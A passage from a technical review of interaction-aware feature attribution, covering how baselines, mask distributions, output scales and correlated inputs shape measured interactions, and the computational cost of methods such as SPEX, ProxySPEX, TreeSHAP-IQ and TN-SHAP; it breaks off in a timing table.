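Suppose there are $c$ classes and every wrong class has the same tiny probability $\epsilon$. The middle matrix then has one eigenvalue of about $c\epsilon$, in the direction of the loss gradient with respect to the logits, and its other eigenvalues are at most about $\epsilon$. With 1,000 classes, the first direction dominates, so the Hessian mostly rescales the gradient map without changing its pattern.

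The researchers confirmed this with ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The two maps were similar when the network was confident and differed considerably when it was uncertain. The researchers conjecture that the map with second derivatives is more faithful in the uncertain cases, which are often the ones that need explaining.

This result sometimes matters when choosing a heatmap, but it doesn't show that interactions are small. If the Hessian is a multiple of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient, the second derivative for pixels $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $g_ig_j$. Every pair of important pixels interacts, and the map stays the same only because the interactions follow the pattern of the gradient. The theorem also concerns very small changes to pixels. Masking a patch is a large change that can switch many ReLU units on or off, and the Hessian doesn't include the interactions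 this causes. Singla and colleagues also score groups of pixels and report that this gives less noisy maps.

### Tasks, regions and newer models

Tasks appear to need interactions when separate pieces of evidence mean little until the model combines them. HotpotQA and DROP are the clearest examples, and matching captions to pictures is another. ImageNet classification can largely be done without interactions between distant regions. In short film reviews, most words push the prediction towards positive or negative by themselves, so additive scores explain most of the variance. Additive scores miss a substantial part of the variance in long reviews, although the task is the same. The short and long groups contain different reviews, so length may not be the cause.

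The size of the regions affects all of these results, because interactions inside a region count towards its main effect. In HotpotQA, main effects explain only about half of the variance or less, even though the regions are whole sentences. Dividing those contexts into words could reveal much more interaction. Comparing sentences in one task with words in another therefore doesn't give a precise ranking of the tasks.

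The models are also small or old by the standards of 2026. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 date from 2014 and 2015, and CLIP from 2021. The language models in these tests have at most 14 billion parameters, and the $R^2$ values for long texts come from DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

It is hard to say in which direction larger models would change the results. The BagNet study found more interaction in more accurate image networks, and a stronger language model might also recover an answer from any of several clues, which would add redundancy. But Zhang and colleagues found about the same number of strong interactions in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their comparison covers only ten selected words or phrases per prompt, so it doesn't show whether larger models combine more information across a long document.

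## Whether an interaction belongs to the model or to the way it is probed

The variance shares for HotpotQA hold for masks that keep each sentence half the time. Other masks would give different shares for the same model and question. An analyst also has to choose a baseline, an output scale and the size of the regions, and each choice can make an interaction appear, disappear or change sign. Some interactions may therefore come from the analysis rather than the model.

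### Baseline

For the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the interaction between the features depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 when both features are visible and 0 otherwise, so the value function is an AND. The second difference is 1 and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). With a baseline of (1, 0), masking the first feature replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays the same. The second difference is now 0 and the Shapley values are (0, 1).

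Rewriting the product shows what happened. For any baseline $(b_1, b_2)$,

$$x_1x_2 = (x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2) + b_2x_1 + b_1x_2 - b_1b_2.$$

The terms after the first product are additive, so the interaction at (1, 1) with baseline $(b_1, b_2)$ is $(1-b_1)(1-b_2)$. A baseline of (2, 0) makes the interaction −1, which turns the synergy into a redundancy.

However, no baseline can produce an interaction in an additive model. If $f = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, the second difference is 0 for every input and baseline. Conversely, if the second difference is 0 for every input and baseline, the function is additive. So whether a function of two features contains an interaction depends only on the function, but the size of the interaction at a given input also depends on the baseline.

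Some researchers think that certain baselines are wrong. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) tests baselines on functions made of additions and multiplications, deriving the true Shapley values from each function's known structure. A score counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true value. In the paper's example, the baseline values learned by its own method gave correct scores, while all the other baselines wrongly gave one variable a positive score. But knowing a function's formula doesn't fully settle which scores are correct, because the same function can be written in different ways. The two sides of the equation above are the same function, but the right-hand side shows main effects that the left-hand side doesn't.

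### Mask distribution

With two regions, the second difference doesn't depend on how often each mask comes up, but the Sobol' indices do. Suppose each region stays visible with probability $p$. For AND, the first-order index is $p/(1+p)$, the total-order index is $1/(1+p)$, and the interaction's share of the variance is $(1-p)/(1+p)$. The indices for OR follow from replacing $p$ with $1-p$, because its output is 0 only when both regions are masked.

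| Chance that a region stays visible | AND: first-order, total-order | AND: interaction share | OR: first-order, total-order | OR: interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09, 0.91 | 82% | 0.47, 0.53 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.33, 0.67 | 33% | 0.33, 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.47, 0.53 | 5% | 0.09, 0.91 | 82% |

Lighter masking doesn't always reduce the share of the variance in a model's output that comes from interactions. It does when the output requires both of two regions (an AND), because most light masks hide at most one of them, and two main effects describe those cases almost perfectly. When either region is enough (an OR), the output changes only if both are hidden. Light masks rarely hide both, but nearly all of the variance they produce comes from the interaction.

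An additive fit explains 43% of the variance of a three-region AND when half of the regions are masked, but 90% when a tenth are masked. On HotpotQA, lighter masks would make additive scores look much better if the model needs several sentences together, but worse if any one of several sentences is enough.

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) extends the Fourier expansion that SPEX uses from equally likely masks to other distributions. It divides the function $\chi_S$ by $2^{|S|}$ times the probability of the mask pattern on $S$, so the effect of $S$ is largest on the rarest patterns. For the AND of two regions, each kept with probability $p = 0.9$, the interaction effect is 0.81 when both are masked and 0.01 at the intact input. Both regions are masked in only one mask out of a hundred. An analyst who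 looked only at the intact input would see almost no interaction, even though the function is purely a conjunction.

### Output scale

Classifiers often add up evidence as a logit and then convert it to a probability. If the logit is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, there is no interaction on the logit scale. The probability, however, is 0.5 with neither region present, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.982 with both, which gives a second difference of −0.28. The second region adds less than the first because the probability is already close to its maximum of 1.

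Adding a constant to the logit can remove this redundancy or turn it into synergy.

| Logit | Both masked | One visible | Both visible | Second difference of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |
| $-2 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| $-4 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |

The two regions combine in the same way in every row, and the sign of their interaction depends only on where the outputs fall on the curve from logits to probabilities. Researchers don't agree on which scale to use. Sarpong and Commey define a multiclass classifier's output as its logit, whereas Oh explains the predicted probability. In the first row, the regions interact clearly on the probability scale but not on the logit scale.

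Other interactions survive any change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. In the kettle sentence, revealing "fails" lowers the score when "never" is masked and raises it when "never" is visible. An additive function would need the same change in both cases, but after any increasing transformation one change is still a fall and the other is still a rise. AND, OR and XOR interactions also survive. With AND, for example, revealing one region changes the output only when the other is visible, and no increasing transformation can make a change equal to no change. An interaction that consists only of unequal steps in the same direction, as in the logit example, is much more likely to come from the scale.

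### Region size

Merging two regions turns their interaction into part of the merged region's main effect. In a three-region AND, merging two lowers the interaction share from 57% to 33%, although the network combines the regions exactly as before.

Splitting a feature has the opposite effect. One-hot encoding, a common way to feed a categorical feature to a model, replaces the feature with one yes-or-no variable per category. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, point out that this leads analysts to study "fictitious interactions" between the new variables. A colour feature with three values becomes three variables with eight combinations, only three of which can occur. A standard Fourier analysis weights all eight equally, including an object that is both red and blue, and may report an interaction between "red"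 and "blue" even though the original data have only one colour feature.

Merging two patches into one region is a special case of changing the mask distribution. The patches are then always masked together, so the masks that hide only one of them (10 and 01) never occur. Those are the only masks that distinguish AND, OR and the average.

### Correlated inputs

The Hoeffding decomposition assumes that its variables are independent. Masks can satisfy this assumption, but when an analyst applies Sobol' indices to the inputs themselves, correlations between the inputs can look like interactions or hide them.

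*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) illustrates this with exam scores. Suppose that doing the homework and studying for ten hours each add 4 points to a student's score. Half of the students do the homework, half study, and 75% do both or neither. The score is additive and has a variance of 12. Knowing only whether a student did the homework explains 9 of the 12, because students who did it have usually studied as well, so the first-order index of homework is 0.75. Knowing whether the student studied leaves only 3 of the 12 unexplained, so the total-order index of homework is 0.25. This violates the rule that the first-order index never exceeds the total-order index.

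In a second example, homework is worth 4 points and attending a review session is worth 2, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Only 25% of students did both or neither. Students who attended have the same average score as those who didn't, because the points they gained from the session are offset by the homework points they more often missed. Attendance then has a first-order index of 0 and a total-order index of 0.25. If the inputs were independent, these values would mean that attendance affects the score only through interactions, but the score here is a plain sum of the two inputs' points.

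| Points in the exam | How often the two variables agree | First-order indices | Total-order indices | Interaction in the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for homework + 4 for studying | 75% | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | No |
| 4 for homework + 2 for review session | 25% | 0.75, 0 | 1, 0.25 | No |
| 8 for either homework or studying | 75% | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.40 | Yes |

Explanations of a single prediction have the same problem if they fill in missing features from data that match the known ones, as the Shapley residuals of a linear model showed. For example, a student in the first row did the homework and studied. The average prediction is 4 points if we know neither fact, 7 if we know only one and 8 if we know both. The second difference is 8 − 7 − 7 + 4 = −2, which indicates redundancy even though the model is additive. If we fill in the missing feature without regard to the known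 one, the averages are 4, 6, 6 and 8, and the second difference is 0.

Features can be redundant in the data without interacting in the model, and the two are easy to confuse. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, generate data in which the target equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $x_1^3$. They add the features in random order and record how much each one reduces the prediction error. Whichever feature is added first provides most of the reduction, so their score marks the pair as strongly redundant, while SHAP interaction values show no interaction. They count this as a limitation of SHAP, but the redundancy is in the data. A model that simply returns $x_1$ has no interaction, so zero is the correct value for it.

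### DIP and the house prices

König and colleagues' method, DIP (short for "disentangling interactions and dependencies"), separates the two. It starts from predictive power, which is the variance of the target that a set of features explains, written $v$. For two features, let $f$ be the best possible predictor, $g = g_1 + g_2$ the best additive predictor, and $h = f - g$ what the additive one misses. Then

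$$v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid x_2]) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid x_1]) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2).$$

The left-hand side is what the features explain together minus the sum of what each explains alone. On the right, only $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ comes from interaction. The next two terms measure how well each feature predicts the other's main effect, and the last measures whether the main effects tend to rise and fall together. In the first exam example the equation is 12 − 9 − 9 = 0 − 1 − 1 − 4, so all of the overlap is due to dependence. The same formula works for two groups of features, and interactions inside a group then count towards that group's main effect. Each decomposition needs only three more model fits, whatever the size of the groups.

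The paper applies DIP to a data set of 20,433 Californian districts, where the task is to predict the median house price in 1990. The conventional importance score is LOCO (leave one covariate out), the predictive power lost when one refits the model without a feature. Longitude and latitude have the highest LOCO scores, but DIP attributes most of their scores to interactions, since longitude helps little in predicting prices without latitude to pinpoint the location. Ocean proximity predicts prices well by itself but has a low LOCO score because longitude and latitude can replace it. A single score per feature would therefore mislead readers about all three.

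A second data set shows why the distinction is needed. For 6,496 wines, residual sugar is among the most important features for predicting quality, but mainly in combination with others. With density, this happens because the two are positively correlated and have opposite effects on quality, not because they interact. Each masks the other's effect until the model has both, as with the homework and the review session.

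Without a separate fit of the additive model, the effects of interaction and correlation between features can be impossible to tell apart. König and colleagues compare $x_1 + x_2$ for independent normal features with $x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt6\,x_1x_2$ for normal features with a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains exactly half of the variance, so both Sobol' indices are 0.5 and the gap between them is zero, even though 26% of the variance in the second case comes from interaction.

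DIP describes how features predict a target across a whole data set and is explicitly not intended to explain the mechanism of a particular model. It doesn't replace a heatmap for a single photograph.

### Generalising the decomposition

Statisticians have also extended the Hoeffding decomposition to dependent inputs. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires the joint density of the inputs to stay at or above a fixed fraction of the density they would have if any one group of inputs were independent of the rest. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) requires two milder conditions. No set of inputs may determine another (unless one contains the other), and the statistical dependence between sets must stay below a degenerate limit.

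Under these conditions, any output with finite variance has a unique decomposition in which each effect is uncorrelated with the effects of the smaller sets inside it. Effects of sets that don't contain one another can now be correlated, so each set has two contributions. The structural contribution is the variance of the set's effect. The correlative contribution is the sum of that effect's covariances with other effects, and it can be negative. In the first exam example, homework and studying each have a structural contribution of 4 and a correlative contribution of 2. These four contributions add up to 12, and the interaction contributes zero.

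This restores a sensible answer for additive functions, but Il Idrissi and colleagues note that requiring effects to be uncorrelated with their subsets is a choice, and that another rule could give a different decomposition.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also define a "pure interaction effect", a term that König and colleagues use differently. Il Idrissi and colleagues mean the interaction's share of the variance when each input keeps its own distribution but all inputs vary independently. For $x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt6\,x_1x_2$ this share is 75% whatever the correlation in the data, because it describes how the formula combines its inputs. König and colleagues mean the share of the variance that the best additive model misses on the actual data, which is 26% for the same formula at a correlation of 0.5. This share approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1, because $x_1x_2$ is then nearly $x_1^2$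 and a single feature can predict it.

When some combinations of inputs never occur, the decomposition is not even unique. Ferrere and colleagues (2025) say there is no agreed way to choose the best one, and suggest adding a penalty that favours few terms. In their 2026 paper, they likewise prefer the simplest decomposition, meaning one with mostly low-order effects. This preference is reasonable, but an explanation chosen for having few interactions is not evidence that the model has few.

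### Masked inputs are not natural inputs

Drawing masks independently avoids all of these difficulties. The indices keep their order, the variance shares add up to 1 and the decomposition is unique. But the model then has to process inputs unlike any it was trained on, such as a photograph with sixty grey squares or a review with half its words missing. In the Californian data, combining one district's longitude with another's latitude can place a house in the Pacific.

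For tabular data, Oh notes that filling in some features without regard to the others can create unrealistic combinations and force the model to extrapolate, while filling them in from matching data keeps the combinations realistic but changes what is being measured.

Which of these is worse depends on what one wants to know. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, both 0 or both 1, and compare a model that computes $x_1x_2$ with one that computes their average. The two models agree on every real input, so a user who cares only about predictions on those inputs can ignore the difference. Masking the features independently reveals that the first model is a conjunction and the second a sum. An engineer who expects one of the two sensors behind these features to fail needs to know this, because if one sensor reads 0 while the other reads 1, the first model outputs 0 and the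 second outputs 1/2.

A joint effect under heavy masking is harder to interpret for images. Two patches might interact because the network combines an eye with an ear, or because it responds to two adjacent grey squares as if they were part of some other object. Repeating the measurement with a blurred filler instead of grey would help separate these explanations.

### Are interactions artefacts?

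Several of the cases above support the view that interactions are artefacts of the analysis and that explanations should leave them out. The −0.28 in the logit example comes from the conversion to probabilities, the "red and blue" interaction from the encoding, and the redundancy between homework and studying from the filler. Additive scores would at least spare readers these artefacts.

But additive scores depend on the same choices. Moving the baseline of $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) removed the interaction, but it also changed the scores from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). Even in a purely additive model, a feature's score, $g_1(x_1) - g_1(b_1)$, changes with the baseline. For XOR, the first-order index of each region is 0 when regions stay visible half of the time and 0.39 when they stay visible 90% of the time. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution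 methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Dependence on the analyst's choices is therefore not a reason to discard interactions while keeping additive scores.

Another problem with the argument is that some properties of an interaction do not depend on the mask distribution. In the kettle sentence, raising the chance that a word stays visible from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the interaction's share of the variance from 62% to 10%, so the share is a poor description of the model by itself. But "fails" still lowers the score without "never" and raises it with "never", under any mask distribution and on any increasing scale. Only a different filler could change this, and an analyst can check by replacing "never" with other words instead of a mask token. An interaction that persists under such checks is as well established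 as any additive score.

The other conclusion is that every attribution, additive or not, answers a particular question, which the analyst has to state. Sarpong and Commey defend this position, writing that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report their assumptions along with their heatmaps.

The purpose of an explanation often rules out some ways of probing the model. An editor who wants to know which single word to cut needs the effect of removing each word from the full text, not an average over texts with half their words missing. A rejected loan applicant needs a comparison with an applicant who would have been accepted, not with an input of zeros. A bank that acts on a probability needs effects measured in probabilities, even if part of the interaction comes from the curve that converts logits to probabilities,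 because that curve affects its decisions. A developer who wants to know whether a network combines evidence additively should look at logits.

An analyst can try several baselines and then state the question that fits the most attractive map, so stating the question is most useful before seeing the result. Some questions also have no single answer, however carefully the analyst words them. If two features never vary separately in the data, whether they interact in real inputs remains open, and only artificial inputs can show how the model would treat them apart.

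## What it costs to find interactions

The choice of baseline, mask distribution and output scale determines the value function's interactions, but finding them may take too much computation. An image of 121 patches has 7,260 pairs of patches, 287,980 triples and $2^{121}$ subsets. These counts are the main practical reason to use additive scores, which need only 121 numbers.

The argument doesn't distinguish the computation needed to run the model from the computation needed to search through the candidate interactions. Each run on a masked input gives some information about every set of regions, so an analyst doesn't need a separate experiment for each pair. HSIC attribution, for example, scores 1,176 pairs of patches using the same runs it uses to score single patches.

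Butler and colleagues roughly estimate the number of runs with a rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few nonzero components from few measurements. The number of measurements grows with the number of nonzero components times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Among $n$ regions there are at most $n^k$ candidate sets of order $k$, whose logarithm is only $k \log n$. For 121 patches, allowing sets of up to five raises the number of candidates from 121 to about 208 million, but by this rule it multiplies the runs by only about four if the number of important terms stays the same. Most of the difficulty is in searching the candidates for those terms.

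### Trying every set

An exact interaction index needs the model's output for every mask. Twenty regions have 1,048,576 masks, which take about three hours at a hundred runs per second. Thirty regions would take four months.

Approximate methods run the model on a sample of masks, but most of them still estimate one number for every set of regions up to the chosen order. SHAP-IQ, a sampling method for Shapley-type interaction indices, and the usual estimators of Faith-Shap both do this. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 regions.

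How many regions a regression can handle depends on the order, which is the size of the largest interactions it includes. In the SPEX experiments, the Faith-Banzhaf regression could include pairs for inputs of up to 63 regions, triples for up to 31 and sets of four for up to 15. None of these fits had more than about 5,000 unknowns. An explanation of 121 patches that stops at pairs has 7,382 unknowns (a constant, 121 single terms and 7,260 pairs), not far above that. Adding triples raises the number to 295,362, and adding sets of four raises it to almost 8.8 million. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that listing every set is feasible for low orders and inputs that are not too long. They add that in those cases a regression on the Fourier coefficients, with a penalty that favours few terms, usually predicts outputs better than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf.

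So the computation needed to enumerate interactions is a strong objection to high-order explanations of long inputs, but a weak objection to pairwise explanations on an ordinary patch grid.

### How SPEX finds interactions without listing them

SPEX looks for the large coefficients in the Fourier expansion over masks. It assumes that there are few of them and that each involves only a few regions.

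It starts by choosing masks on which coefficients collide in a known way. With three regions, for example, it could run the model only on the masks 000, 110, 101 and 011, which all show an even number of regions. On these masks, region 1 is visible if and only if exactly one of regions 2 and 3 is visible. The Fourier functions of {1} and {2, 3} are therefore equal on all four masks, and the outputs determine only the sum $F(\{1\}) + F(\{2,3\})$. Likewise, {2} collides with {1, 3}, {3} with {1, 2}, and the empty set with {1, 2, 3}, so the eight coefficients fall into four bins of two.

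For longer inputs, SPEX draws $b$ random patterns of regions and combines them in all $2^b$ ways. Each combination gives a mask that makes a region visible if it appears in an odd number of the chosen patterns. The masks sort all $2^n$ coefficients into $2^b$ bins, and a Fourier transform of the model's outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. The main experiments use $b = 8$, or 256 bins. If only a few dozen coefficients are large, most will be the only large one in their bin.

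A bin's total shows the size of such a coefficient but not which regions it belongs to. To identify the regions, SPEX shifts the masks by flipping the state of certain regions in every mask, then runs the model again. Suppose the bin shared by {1} and {2, 3} has a total of 0.4, and we flip region 2 in all four masks. The total stays at 0.4 if the coefficient belongs to {1} and becomes −0.4 if it belongs to {2, 3}, because the flip reverses the sign of every Fourier function that includes region 2.

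Flipping each of 121 regions in turn would identify any interaction but take 121 shifts. SPEX instead flips groups of regions, so the sign of a bin shows whether the interaction contains an odd or even number of the regions in the group. It takes the groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that can locate a few wrong bits in a long message from a small number of parity checks. Here, the regions in the interaction correspond to the wrong bits. For interactions of up to five regions, 40 shifts are enough for any input of 93 to 215 regions. With 121 regions, there are 208 million possible sets of up to five, so any method based on yes-or-no answers would need at least 28 answers.

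The other coefficients in a bin act as noise and can make SPEX misread a sign. Kang and colleagues prove that the code still identifies the interaction if the number of regions in it plus the number of misread signs is at most $t$, which they set to 5. The code is therefore guaranteed to identify a pair with up to three misread signs, but a five-region interaction only if no signs are misread. SPEX also retries the decoding with the least certain signs reversed, which sometimes recovers interactions beyond this limit.

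To separate large coefficients that share a bin, SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of patterns, so that coefficients that collide in one grouping usually fall into different bins in another. Suppose {2, 3} and {5} share a bin in the first grouping, but {5} is alone in the second. SPEX decodes {5} there, estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from its bins in all three groupings. This leaves {2, 3} alone in its bin in the first grouping, so SPEX can decode it too. This process, called message passing, continues until no bin yields a new coefficient.

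The number of model runs is approximately

$$C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \log n,$$

where $C = 3$ is the number of groupings, $2^b$ the number of bins and $t \log n$ the approximate number of shifts. Butler and colleagues quote about 20,000 runs for 100 regions. The SPEX paper's own table gives more, 31,488, for inputs of that length with $b = 8$, which is 3 groupings × 256 masks × 41 versions (40 shifted and one unshifted). Length adds little to this, since inputs of nearly 2,000 regions need 43,008 runs. The choice of masks doesn't depend on the outputs, so all the runs can take place in parallel.

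The theory behind SPEX is incomplete. Kang and colleagues developed it from a sparse Fourier algorithm that failed on every problem in the paper, and they leave the theoretical analysis of their modified version to future work. The decoding result covers one bin at a time and does not guarantee that SPEX finds all the important interactions.

### Replacing the code with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it exploits nesting, which means that when a set of regions has a strong interaction, its subsets tend to have strong effects too.

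The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs, with each region visible half the time, then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the remaining errors of the earlier trees combined. A tree first splits on the region that most reduces the error, then splits further within each branch, so it tends to build up an interaction from smaller subsets of its regions.

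The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be calculated exactly, starting from the leaves. If a node splits on region $i$, and a set $S$ has coefficient $L$ in the branch where $i$ is masked and $R$ in the branch where it is visible, then at the node

$$F(S) = \frac{L+R}{2}, \qquad F(S \cup i) = \frac{L-R}{2}.$$

The kettle sentence fits a tree with four leaves. With "never" masked, the output is 0.5 when "fails" is masked and 0.1 when it is visible, so this branch has a constant of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.2 for "fails". With "never" visible, the corresponding outputs are 0.4 and 0.9, so the constant is 0.65 and the coefficient is −0.25. At the root, the coefficients are (0.3 − 0.65)/2 = −0.175 for "never", (0.2 − 0.25)/2 = −0.025 for "fails", and (0.2 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225 for the pair. These match the values calculated from the definition.

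ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients over all the trees and keeps the largest. It may then refit them to the original outputs by regression, if cross-validation shows that this helps. Butler and colleagues report that it predicts outputs as well as SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. For a large model, where nearly all the time goes into running it, the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

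The table compares the runs needed for 121 regions. The Sobol attribution method uses $N(d+2)$ runs with $N = 32$. The ProxySPEX budgets use the same range as the experiments, from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ masks.

| Method | Model runs for 121 regions |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 122 |
| ProxySPEX, smallest to largest budget | about 1,700 to 6,700 |
| First-order and total-order indices | 3,936 |
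| Archipelago's test of every pair | 14,764 |
| SPEX with 256 bins | 31,488 |
| All interactions, exactly | about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ |

ProxySPEX can therefore take about as much computation as a map of total-order indices. In the experiments, it also did better than LASSO, an additive fit, when both used the same masks. So for anyone who already has a few thousand masked outputs, finding interactions may add only the time it takes to fit some trees.

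It is less clear how few runs SPEX itself needs. Kang and colleagues also tried 16 bins instead of 256, which takes a sixteenth of the runs, and write that SPEX still often outperformed linear models. In the ProxySPEX experiments, SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets, even though the smallest budget for long reviews was more than twice what 16 bins require. Largely the same researchers wrote both papers, and the later one, on ProxySPEX, is probably the better guide for long inputs.

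### Attention heads and training images

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to parts of a model rather than parts of an input. In one test, the regions were the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and masking a head meant setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Each evaluation took 1.7 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so 5,000 took about two and a half hours. At that speed, SPEX's 31,488 evaluations would take about 15 hours.

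ProxySPEX and LASSO were each used to decide which attention heads to remove from a model. Given the same 5,000 evaluations, ProxySPEX kept heads that gave higher accuracy on other questions than the heads LASSO kept, at every level of pruning and in all three groups of layers.

In another test, the researchers treated each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, as a region. Each run meant training a new classifier on half of the images. Earlier researchers had trained 300,000 such classifiers, far fewer than the 1.25 billion pairs of images. ProxySPEX still found pairs that looked plausible, such as near-duplicates that were redundant with each other. But the researchers judged these pairs by eye, and most people can't afford to train 300,000 networks.

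### When the assumptions fail

SPEX works only when few coefficients are large, because it can identify a large coefficient only when no other shares its bin. With 80 large coefficients, roughly the number it found for the longest film reviews, each has a 73% chance of being alone in a given grouping and a 98% chance of being alone in at least one of the three. With 1,000, the chances fall to 2% and 6%, and message passing soon stalls. More bins would help, but doubling the bins also doubles the number of runs.

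Both assumptions can fail even for a simple rule. If the output is 1 only when ten particular regions are all visible, the Fourier expansion has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, and 386 of them involve more than five regions. Random masks also rarely leave all ten regions visible, which hampers any method that samples masks.

ProxySPEX relies on nesting instead of a code. Under XOR, neither region reduces the error by itself, so splitting on one of them helps a tree no more than splitting on an irrelevant region. Butler and colleagues tested this weakness with a synthetic function made of ten random interactions of order five and no smaller terms, and boosted trees predicted it poorly. SPEX doesn't need the smaller terms, but its code can't tolerate any misread signs when interactions are of order five.

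Real models may rarely behave like this synthetic function. One of the paper's measures of nesting, which is close to what a tree requires, counts the large interactions that can be built up one region at a time with every intermediate set also large. Nearly all large interactions met this condition on film reviews and captioned photographs, but this result covers only two tasks and two small models.

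Users can check for failure by calculating $R^2$ on masks they didn't use for fitting, although a high value doesn't rule out an interaction that only rare masks reveal.

### Exact interactions for tree ensembles

If the model being explained is itself a set of decision trees, no sampling is necessary. *Beyond TreeSHAP*, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, presents TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes exact Shapley interactions of any order in one pass through each tree. It extends TreeSHAP, which does the same for Shapley values.

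The algorithm depends on following both branches when a tree tests a feature whose value is unknown, and weighting each branch by its share of the training data. Suppose a leaf has a value of 1, and an input reaches it by passing two tests, on different features, that each send half of the data toward that leaf. The leaf then contributes 1/4 to the prediction if both features are unknown, 1/2 if one is known and 1 if both are. The second difference is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4, which equals (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/2). Because each leaf's contribution is a product with one factor per feature, so is the interaction. A feature that the tree never tests on the way to a leaf has no interactions at that leaf.

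An interaction index also has to average over all subsets of the other features on the path. Subsets of the same size have the same weight, so only the sum for each size matters. TreeSHAP-IQ stores these sums as the coefficients of a polynomial, so a path with ten features needs 11 coefficients rather than a separate value for each of its 1,024 subsets.

Muschalik and colleagues apply the algorithm to a model of Californian house prices. For one district, latitude has a positive Shapley value, but most of that value comes from an interaction with longitude.

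The same approach works for the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap. However, it is exact only for trees and only with this way of handling unknown features, which uses the training data, so the results measure something different from those computed with a fixed baseline.

### Tensor-network surrogates

For other models, one can first fit a surrogate whose structure makes the indices easy to calculate. The value function of $n$ regions is a table of $2^n$ numbers. A tensor network represents this table as one small table per region, linked by shared indices. The bond dimension, which is the number of values a shared index can take, limits how much the state of one part of the input can affect the contribution of another. For 121 regions arranged in a chain with a bond dimension of 10, the small tables hold about 24,000 numbers in total.

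Heidari and colleagues use such a surrogate in TN-SHAP. They calculate a region's Shapley value by averaging its effect over $t$, the probability that each other region is visible. With $n$ regions, the effect is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ points determine it. Each point takes two evaluations of the surrogate, one with the region visible and one with it masked. An interaction of order $k$ takes $2^k(n-k+1)$ evaluations, which is 480 for a pair among 121 regions. Scoring all 7,260 pairs would take about 3.5 million evaluations of the surrogate, but no further runs of the model.

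On tabular data, TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for interactions, at similar accuracy. TN-SHAP fits one surrogate model for a group of similar inputs, so the speedup would probably be smaller for someone who needs only one explanation. The results are exact for the surrogate but approximate for the original model.

Tensor networks can represent some functions that don't suit SPEX. For example, the AND of ten regions has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, but it is a single product, so a tensor network can represent it with a bond dimension of 1. The surrogate would still have to learn it from masks that nearly always give an output of 0.

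The order of the small tables in the chain also matters. Suppose each word of a caption interacts only with its own patch of a picture. If all the words come before all the patches, the link in the middle has to carry information about every word. A small bond dimension is enough if each word sits next to its patch, but to arrange them this way, an analyst would have to know in advance which word interacts with which patch.

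For molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau's TN-SHAP-G treats the atoms as regions and uses a tensor network with the same links as the molecule. With as few as 50 model runs, the method's scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values (1 would mean that they were proportional). SHAP-IQ and GraphSVX, a sampling method for graphs, needed 10 to 100 times as many runs.

This efficiency depends on interactions being mostly local. Heidari and Rabusseau note that dense interactions between distant parts of the graph may require larger bond dimensions or a different arrangement. This would often be a problem for text, since a HotpotQA answer can depend on three sentences far apart in a 128-sentence context.

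### Seconds per image

Counting model runs doesn't give a direct comparison with methods that use gradients. Mehrotra and colleagues timed several methods on the same ImageNet photographs, and the table shows the average seconds per image. CASO, from Singla and colleagues, adds second derivatives to a gradient heatmap.

| Network | Integrated Gradients | CASO | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
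| VGG | 0.13 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
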